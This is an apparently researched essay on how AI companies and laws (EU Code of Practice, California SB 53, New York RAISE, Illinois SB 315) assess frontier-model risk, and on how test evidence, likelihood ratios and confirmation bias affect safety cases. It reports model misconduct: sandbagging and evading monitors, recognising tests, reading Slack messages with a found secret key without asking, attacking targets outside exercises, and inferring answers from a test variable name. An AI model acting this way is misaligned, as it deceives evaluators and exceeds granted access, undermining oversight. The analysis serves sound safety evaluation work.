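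Williams and Freund were at first unhappy that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, because this makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. Breaking a promise to pause attracts public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would cause the same reaction. They came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep.

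Anthropic's new policy greatly changes the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Now it has to describe the risk and explain its decision, and no finding in a risk report automatically stops a release.

### Whether anyone will produce a strong safety case

A company might not be able to prove that a very capable model is safe. A high-assurance safety case would have to show, with evidence outsiders could audit, that the chance of an existential catastrophe was a small fraction of one percent. For a model that could replace top human experts, the company would have to show that the best state hackers couldn't steal the weights, that insiders couldn't use the model to seize power, and that the model wasn't secretly pursuing its own goals.

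The last of these may be the hardest. Suppose that after its tests a company puts the chance of catastrophe from a deceptive model at 4%, and its limit is 0.5%. To get below the limit, the company needs further evidence that is more than eight times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. Good behaviour in another round of tests may be much weaker evidence than that, because a deceptive model would also try to behave well in tests.

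Reaching that level of security and evidence could take years. A company that paused alone for that long would probably stop being a frontier developer, and its managers can tell themselves that the world is safer with their company at the front. So there is good reason to doubt that any company will wait to build such a model until it has a high-assurance case. The doubt is weaker if the limit is 5% instead of a fraction of one percent, and would be weaker still if governments made every developer wait.

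Even an incomplete safety case can help a company find where its argument is weakest. But if the company would release the model whether or not it could finish the case, an honest estimate of the risk is more useful to readers than a document whose form implies that release depended on passing.

### Whether frameworks require proof that safeguards are enough

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI rated the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They say a company should first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then choose measurable signs of danger, specify how strong its safeguards must be when each sign appears, and use a risk model to justify why safeguards that strong would keep the remaining risk below the limit. If it can't make its safeguards that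 strong, it should pause.

None of the companies came close to this. Every one scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. That undermines any proof that the safeguards are sufficient, because sufficiency depends on how much risk is acceptable. The median score was 17% for analysing and evaluating risk and 21% for risk treatment, which covers safeguards. Many companies committed to developing safeguards later instead of specifying them, and used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause.

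Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting practices their peers already have. The ratings are partly subjective, and they cover written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than it has promised. They also date from 2025, before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and introduced regular risk reports.

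### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far mostly required companies to explain themselves, though they could settle the burden of proof for every developer at once. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) for the most advanced models. *AI Act Documents*, by the experts who led the drafting, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

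Two more state laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed on 6 July. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois as the first state to require independent safety audits.

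The main duties in all three states fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Rules | What the developer must show | To whom | When | Who can refuse release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Why it considers the model's risks acceptable, in a model report | The European Commission's AI Office | By the time the model goes on the EU market | Nobody in advance, but the Commission can act afterwards |
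| California SB 53 | Summaries of its risk assessments and their results | The public, and the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | At or before release, and normally every three months for internal use | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | The same summaries | The public, and an office in the Department of Financial Services for internal use | The same | Nobody on grounds of danger |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same summaries, and compliance with the act in a yearly audit | The public, the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | The same, with audits from 2028 | Nobody on grounds of danger |

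The Code comes closest to putting the burden of proof on the developer. Its first commitment, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, is to a framework for ensuring that systemic risks (the AI Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models) are acceptable. In the model report, the developer must justify its judgement that a particular model's risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Having to put those conditions in writing is a useful safeguard against a predetermined conclusion.

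Each company still proposes its own definition of an acceptable risk, but the chapter sets a very high standard of proof for the choice of methods. Developers will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art unless they can "conclusively" rule out a risk with less advanced ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, and notes that companies that sign the Code have less administrative work than those that prove compliance in other ways.

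METR's (2025) template for companies that follow the Code has a section on "similarly safe or safer models". Comparing a new model with one that a company has already shown to be safe is very different from pointing to a rival's dangerous model, because the first comparison can save work without letting the accepted level of risk gradually rise.

The EU does not license models before release, but under the AI Act the Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that don't comply. The model is already on the market by the time the Commission uses these powers, and the Commission has to make a case for using them.

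The American laws do not set a maximum acceptable risk. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers have to publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it. But a company could report in a published summary that its model poses a serious catastrophic risk, release the model the same day, and comply with the disclosure rules, as long as its own framework allowed the release. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

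All three states include a limited form of marginal risk in their definitions. The risk from a model's output does not count if the same information is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad category of AI that includes chatbots). A company can therefore use this exception to discount what anyone could learn from a textbook, but not what people could learn from a rival's chatbot.

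California's rule on false statements, which New York and Illinois have copied almost word for word, comes closest to a legal test of the assessments themselves. A developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The exemption for statements made in good faith covers only those that were reasonable under the circumstances.

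Suppose Tarn's grading software lost six workable protocols, and Tarn reported the wrong count. The exception should protect the company if nobody could reasonably have noticed the fault, but perhaps not if staff had complained about the software for months. The report that Tarn's managers ordered in advance is a harder case. Every number in it was true, but it could still be misleading if it implied that the trial had decided the release. The state would probably need internal messages or a witness to prove that. In New York and Illinois the attorney general has to bring the case, so the state has to prove that the company misled people, and the company never has to prove in court that its model is safe.

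A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The objection has some merit for interviews and blog posts, which are optional. Companies still have to produce the required summaries, though they can make them short and bland.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Lawmakers cut the maximum under California's SB 53 from $10 million while the bill was going through, according to an analysis for the State Assembly, and Stelling and colleagues put the final figure at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A model that brings in $5 billion a year earns $1 million in less than two hours. The threat of a public lawsuit for misleading people about a catastrophe may well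 matter more than the fines.

New York and Illinois forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the statement mainly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day. New York's office can consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for more evidence later.

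Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor, who gets access to unredacted documents, reports on whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. The company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

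The audited duties include the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor may have to consider whether a company described its risks honestly. But the act does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe enough, and it gives the auditor no power to stop a release. A company whose framework sets weak thresholds could pass the audit by following them.

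## What evidence supports a claim of safety, and how strongly

A standard of proof is only useful if some evidence could meet it. Companies rely on automated tests, trials with volunteers, experts who try to misuse a model, attacks on its safeguards, the judgement of their own staff, and experience after release. Most of this evidence is better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it's safe. For example, an expert who gets a model to break into a fully updated web browser has shown that it can do so, but if the expert fails after a week of trying, somebody else might still succeed with a different approach.

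### Three questions to ask of any test

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) assesses tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro on three points that apply to any test: whether it measures the dangerous ability, whether the model clearly fell short, and whether the result carries over to real use.

Tarn's first trial, with forty volunteers, does poorly on all three. The volunteers were asked to write a laboratory protocol, but the danger is that somebody grows a pathogen, which also takes practical skill. Eight of them (20%) succeeded, and the threshold was 30%. With forty people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 35%, so the true rate could be above the threshold. A real attacker could also spend months and use several models at once. Leaving out the practical work probably makes the model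 look more dangerous than it is, while the limited time makes it look safer, and nobody can tell from the count which effect is larger.

### Automated tests

Automated tests are cheap, and a company can repeat them on every version of a model and compare the scores with those of human experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, one of the things an amateur would need to make a biological weapon. For three of them, OpenAI set the threshold at roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts reach. For the fourth, a test of tacit knowledge, it used the experts' most common answers.

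| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra had passed three of the four thresholds and treated it as High in biology as a precaution. The pass on tacit knowledge, meaning things people normally learn only by doing the work, depends entirely on OpenAI counting refusals as correct answers. Astra needed 48 correct answers out of 60. Its score was equivalent to 38, and it declined to give full answers to another 16. Counting those as correct probably overstates what Astra knows, but it is the right way to decide whether the company can rule out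 danger, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

Refusals are a common problem in elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about outside tests of Claude Fable 5, explains that prompts Anthropic's filters flagged never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered instead. Programmers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal, and an evaluator who scored those refusals as failures was partly measuring the filters.

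OpenAI used four other tests to check whether Astra could help an expert develop a new biological threat, which would make it Critical. For these it also ran a version of the model without the usual refusals. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, by a wide margin on one (0.45 against 0.75) and a narrower one on another (0.53 against 0.60). It is less clear whether the tests measure the dangerous ability. In one, the model predicts how small changes affect a well-studied human protein. OpenAI describes such tasks as proxies and its thresholds as preliminary.

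A low score can also be misleading. In a test OpenAI has since retired, the model had to find the one protein in five that would bind to a target. Astra scored 0%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. Picking at random would be right about 20% of the time, so the zero probably reflects Astra's approach to the task more than a lack of knowledge about proteins. OpenAI also noticed that some unfinished versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test software.

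High scores don't always predict how well an AI performs in real use. In METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI agent working on real software tasks often wrote code that passed every automatic check, but the code very rarely passed human review.

### Trials with volunteers

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. This tests the risk of misuse much more directly than giving the model an exam, but it is slow and expensive. Of the seven companies covered by the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported an uplift trial, with eight to ten people in each group.

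Two larger trials came out in February 2026, and their results look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices tried to solve hard biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI outscored the experts.

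In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the participants with AI thought less of its help as the weeks went on.

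Both trials used models from around the middle of 2025, so the contrast is a good reason to doubt that test scores in biology translate directly into practical ability. It is weaker evidence that the models were safe, because only nine people in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks. The confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from a reduction of about three quarters to an increase of 2.6 times. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%.

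Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Anthropic cites the 1.42 figure in its August report. People with AI were also more likely to get through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. With more time, some of that progress might have led to completed tasks.

Elicitation is a problem in these trials too. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models. A trial measures what its participants can do with a model, and a more practised attacker might do better.

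### Experts and attackers

Red-teaming by experts can uncover weaknesses and dangers that nobody thought to write a test for. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists several weaknesses, including that the model made its plans too complicated and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. In Anthropic's uplift trial with a catastrophic biology scenario, no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both highly dependent on the model's help and credible to carry out.

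Other specialists are more worried. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues from examples of models' guidance that they can already help motivated users develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial is a reason to be careful about inferring practical help from good guidance, because few novices completed the work even with that guidance. But the trial doesn't settle whether models help people with more skill.

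Experts can judge hacking more easily, because an attack either works or it doesn't. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later it had one that worked on the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The targets may have differed in difficulty, and OpenAI's experts let Astra run with up to 64 helper agents. Someone who had only Irregular's result could easily have concluded that Astra couldn't break into well-protected software.

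Attacks on a company's safeguards raise a similar problem. Anthropic judges that breaking the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt has a 0.21% chance of working, there is an 88% chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts will succeed. In practice, a company can reduce this risk by blocking accounts that keep trying, but a good attacker learns from each failure.

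Such tests also assume that the safeguards are running. Anthropic's biology filters were switched off for contractors for eleven months, and nobody could have discovered this by attacking the filters.

### Staff judgement and experience after release

A company's staff use a new model on work that no test covers, so their opinion is useful, especially on automated research, where other measurements are scarce. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not believe the speed had doubled.

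People can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools were speeding them up. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is no guide to current models, but the mistake is still relevant because the developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommends a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

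Once a model is in use, the company can see what it does for real users. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found one kind of incident in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and no long-term strategic deception. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic describes how people misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and tries to judge how far AI increased the speed, scale and depth of their attacks. The report provides direct evidence of harm, which no test before release can do. But it covers only the misuse that Anthropic noticed, and it comes too late to inform that model's release, though it can inform the next one.

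### How much a result should change anyone's mind

As with a company's verdict, the strength of a test result depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the result is if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. Suppose Tarn is 80% confident that a model is incapable of helping an amateur make a weapon. It runs a test, and the model fails to show the dangerous ability. An incapable model would fail with probability 0.95. But Tarn put little effort into elicitation, so a capable model would also fail with probability 0.60. The likelihood ratio is

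0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6

A confidence of 80% equals odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by the ratio gives about 6.3 to 1, so Tarn should now be 86% confident. If Tarn had drawn out the model's abilities well, a capable model would have had only a 0.05 probability of failing. The ratio would then be 0.95/0.05, or 19, the odds would be 76 to 1, and Tarn could be nearly 99% confident.

The model failed the test in both cases, and a published table would look the same. A low score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the company ran the test, including how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, and whether anyone removed its refusals.

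Adding more tests helps less than it seems to. Two poorly elicited tests, each with a ratio of 1.6, would together raise Tarn's confidence to about 91% if their errors were independent. But if Tarn used the same weak prompts in both, a capable model that failed one would probably fail the other, so the second result would add very little evidence. OpenAI's four tests for new biological threats have the advantage of using data from different experiments, but all four ask the model to predict experimental results. OpenAI thinks that coming up with ideas is another important obstacle for an attacker, and a model that predicts results poorly could still help with that.

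### When nothing goes wrong

Companies often report that a model did nothing dangerous in a large number of trials. If a model never misbehaves in n independent trials, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/n. If the model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% therefore takes about 600 trials with no misbehaviour.

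OpenAI ran Astra on 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, with another model simulating the responses of the software tools. The monitor gave no flags at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such flags is about 1 in 18,000. That would still allow up to about 55 cases a day in an agent that handled a million tasks a day. The limit also applies only to behaviour the monitor would recognise, on tasks similar to those of OpenAI's staff. Astra received 34 flags at the next level down, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of these cases, Astra found a secret key while looking into a fault and used the key to read Slack messages without asking.

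A few failures in a modest number of trials leave more room for doubt. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra still did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. The observed rate was 0.4%, but the true rate could be above 1%.

A company cannot rule out a catastrophe from experience alone. A year without one shows only that the rate is below about three a year. To show that the rate is below 1% a year, the company would need 300 years without a catastrophe under unchanged conditions. It has to argue from causes instead, by showing that the model lacks the necessary abilities or that the safeguards would stop an attacker.

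### Why ruling danger out is getting harder

Many tests are now too easy. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried, though it may have remembered some of the flaws from training.

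Researchers call a test saturated when a strong model and a dangerously strong one both get nearly full marks. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the result is hardly evidence. Harder tests can distinguish the two models again, and OpenAI has replaced several of its old tests. But each new test needs a new threshold, and OpenAI admits that it had difficulty setting thresholds for three of its new biology tests. Changing the tests also makes it harder to compare a model with earlier ones.

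Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Researchers usually measure this by having another model search the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) for remarks about being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% in one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the rate was 41.1% at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7% at the same high setting.

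Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often showed that it recognised the tests.

A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is mostly a problem for tests of how it chooses to behave. A model that recognizes a biology exam will usually still answer the questions, but one that recognizes a test for misconduct may behave better or worse than usual. The AI Security Institute found that Astra often suspected its hacking exercises were simulated. If Astra attacked outside targets only because it correctly judged that they weren't real, the exercises would overstate the danger.

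It is still unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and nobody can yet correct a test score for it. Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5, even though that model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier ones. When OpenAI excluded every case in its simulated coding tasks where Astra or its predecessor showed signs of recognising a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at the second-highest severity level than its predecessor. This is decent evidence that the improvement is real, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing remarks about tests changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such changes had little effect on models' answers.

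One way to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use is to show it transcripts of both and ask which is which, but this method has its own biases. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that the results depend on which model produced the real-use transcripts, enough to change how models rank. They also found that a prompt that works well on one model can leave another guessing almost at random. A company that used an unsuitable prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that its model can't recognise tests.

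The remaining problem is sandbagging, when a model performs below its real ability in a test. OpenAI found that Astra can sandbag when told to, and can evade monitors designed to catch it. This is weak evidence about whether Astra would sandbag unprompted. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, which is reassuring to the extent that its monitors would have caught it.

In 2025 METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately, partly because an AI review of its reasoning found no sign of it. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to establish that the results weren't misleading. A review of reasoning would be weaker evidence for Astra, because Astra has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI told models how to write their reasoning, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, comparing reasoning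 of similar length.

Even a small chance of sandbagging weakens a good test. Suppose a capable model has a 10% chance of deliberately failing Tarn's well-elicited test without anyone noticing. It would then fail with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 0.145. The likelihood ratio drops from 19 to about 6.6, and Tarn's confidence drops from nearly 99% to 96%, so the remaining doubt almost triples. Running more tests of the same kind would not remove that doubt, because a model that deliberately failed one would probably fail the others too.

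### Putting a number on a whole safety case

A safety case has many parts, and small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment has seven parts, far fewer than a complete safety case, and all of them must hold. Being 95% confident in the fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each part, confidence in the fragment would be only 48%.

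A company's case for safety is stronger if it has separate arguments for the same claim. If either of two arguments would be enough and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%, provided they don't share a flaw. This is a good reason for a company to combine an argument about a model's abilities with one about its safeguards.

A figure like 99.3% is hard to base on anything other than somebody's opinion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried using AI models in place of experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. Other people can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, which is an improvement on a number from an unnamed employee. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

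The reviewers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case, a team that also included Barrett, left likelihood ratios out of their main findings and used phrases such as "weak confirmation" instead. They considered the probabilities highly subjective, and much of the evidence overlapped. The main disagreements were also about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to real use. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the exercise helped them look at it from different angles, but they did not find its results directly useful.

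They are right to distrust a single final figure, which can look far more precise than the opinions behind it. But verbal ratings are subjective too, and when two people have both written "weak", it is harder to see where they disagree. Rough numbers can also settle some questions even when people don't agree on them. For example, the 0.60 probability that a capable model would fail Tarn's poorly elicited test is uncertain. At 0.40, Tarn's confidence would rise to 90%, and at 0.80, only to 83%. If Tarn needs to be 95% sure before it releases the model, the test isn't good enough at any of these three values, and Tarn should run a better one.

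## How an assessment comes to be written towards a set answer

Tarn has a reason to avoid that better test, because the result might stop a release its managers want. Managers can also tell the staff what to conclude, as Tarn's did before its first biology trial. But even without such an order, an assessment can reach a set answer through a series of choices that each seem sensible to the people making them.

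### What the author gains from approval

The company that wants approval usually writes the assessment itself or pays somebody to write it. At an AI company, the staff who write it may also own company shares and be working to a launch date. Few of them would falsify a result, but an assessment involves many judgements on which honest people differ, and someone who hopes for a low estimate of risk can lean slightly towards one in each judgement.

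Small biases compound when probabilities are multiplied. If a hopeful author set each of the three probabilities behind Anthropic's estimate for novel weapons a third too low, their product would be about 70% too low. The top of each of Anthropic's ranges is four to ten times the bottom, so an outsider would struggle to show that any one of the lowered figures was wrong.

Medical researchers have measured this kind of bias. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, compared drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. The manufacturers' studies more often reached favourable results and conclusions, and the standard checks for bias in a study's methods did not explain the difference. A study can follow good methods and still favour its sponsor, for example by comparing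 a new drug with a weak rival. The size of the effect may be quite different for AI models, but independent checks are also harder. Other researchers can run their own trial of a drug, but they can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees.

The judge Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he said that safety cases for British military equipment tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted. He also recommended the work of Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, who warns of the "apologetic" safety case. Its writers avoid uncomfortable truths about a finished system because a redesign would be too expensive or too embarrassing. An AI company is in a similar position once it has paid to train a model.

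### Setting out to show that a system is safe

People asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they usually find some. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this among the criticisms by Nancy Leveson, an engineer who would rather have authors argue that the system is unsafe.

A common way of drawing safety cases can make the problem worse. The author puts a claim such as "the system is safe" at the top of a diagram and splits it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each one. Haddon-Cave warned that such a diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that its complexity can give false comfort. The diagram can also look complete when it leaves out a danger that nobody thought of.

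A team that wants to show that a company's filters block dangerous requests would probably test how well the filters recognise such requests. It might never check whether the filters are running on all of the company's traffic, and for eleven months Anthropic's were not. A team looking hard for danger could have missed this too, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic had decided on its answer in advance. But a team is much more likely to find such a gap if it asks how somebody could reach the model without going through the filters than if it asks only whether the filters work.

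Safety engineers disagree about how serious the problem is. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases as resting on false premises, but consider the objection about confirmation bias credible. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a system safety mailing list, an engineer sees no systematic bias in assessments that use safety cases, and adds that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment in civil aviation, under a different system of approval. This comparison is a fair reason to doubt that safety cases are worse than the alternatives, but it would miss a bias that both systems share.

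### Checking unwelcome results harder

In one version of Tarn's first trial, the graders rechecked only the protocols they had judged workable, because there were more of these than they had expected. Checking like this can distort a result even when every correction is right. Suppose that 13 of the 40 protocols really are workable, which is above the threshold of 12. The graders wrongly reject three of these and wrongly accept three others, so their first count is also 13. They then recheck only those 13, correctly throw out three, and report 10, which is wrong and below the threshold. If they had rechecked all 40, they would also have restored the three they wrongly rejected, and the count would have stayed at 13.

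The answer people already have also affects how they read new evidence. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that they knew was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI.

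GPT-4 was right about 75% of the questions. After their research, participants were more confident on average in its answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence in the wrong ones rose less. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Someone who weighs evidence well will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, but their average confidence in wrong answers should fall.

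After about 16 hours of research each, the participants gave final answers that were right 73% to 74% of the time. They would have done at least as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. Half of them had research guidance that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answers, and that half did no better than the rest.

The participants were not specialists, and experts assessing their own model might do better. The result may also have another explanation, because questions that mislead an AI may have misleading sources online, which would make even an unbiased researcher more confident in the wrong answer. But experts can also make the mistake the participants described. If a search would turn up nothing 80% of the time even when an answer is wrong, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.25 (1/0.8) and should hardly change anyone's mind.

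### Repeating a test until it passes

Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If Tarn runs the test once, it has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing the model. If Tarn instead repeats the test after each failure and stops at the first pass, the chance that an unsafe model passes at least one of four independent tests is

1 − 0.7⁴ = 1 − 0.24 = 0.76

With nine attempts the chance rises to 96%, so almost any unsafe model would get through.

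The reported pass is also much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a safe model passes each test 90% of the time and an unsafe model 30% of the time. A reader who starts at even odds and hears that the model passed a single test should multiply the odds by 0.90/0.30, or 3, and be 75% confident that it is safe. But a safe model is almost certain to pass at least once in four attempts, and an unsafe model has a 76% chance of doing so. The ratio for "it passed within four attempts" is therefore only about 1/0.76, or 1.3, and the reader should be 57% confident.

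A report that mentions only the last test could make a model look fairly safe when the complete record suggests it is unsafe. If a safe model passes each test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time, the probability of three failures followed by a pass is 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009 for the safe model and 0.7³ × 0.3 ≈ 0.10 for the unsafe one. The unsafe model is more than a hundred times as likely to produce that sequence.

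These figures assume that the tests are independent. If Tarn repeated exactly the same test, the chance of a lucky pass would be lower than 76%. But staff tend to change something after a failure, such as the prompts or the grading rules, and each change gives the model a new chance to pass. Moving the threshold after seeing the score can have the same effect without another test.

Many changes to tests are reasonable. A company should fix a fault like the variable name that gave Astra a clue to the answers, whatever the model scored. The danger is that people look for faults only after a result they dislike. Tarn's staff can ask themselves whether they would have made the same change if the model had passed.

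Repeating a test can also be good practice. A company that tries a hundred times to draw out a dangerous ability and reports the one success is doing careful elicitation. But a company misleads its readers if it draws out the ability several times, changes the test until the model fails, and then reports the failure.

### Nimrod and the safety case as paperwork

When everyone already believes a system is safe, a safety assessment may seem like a formality. Safety researchers Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that make people more confident without giving them new information about the danger. They illustrate it with past accidents, which can't show how common it is. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod is an unusually well-documented example, because a public inquiry examined how it was written and approved.

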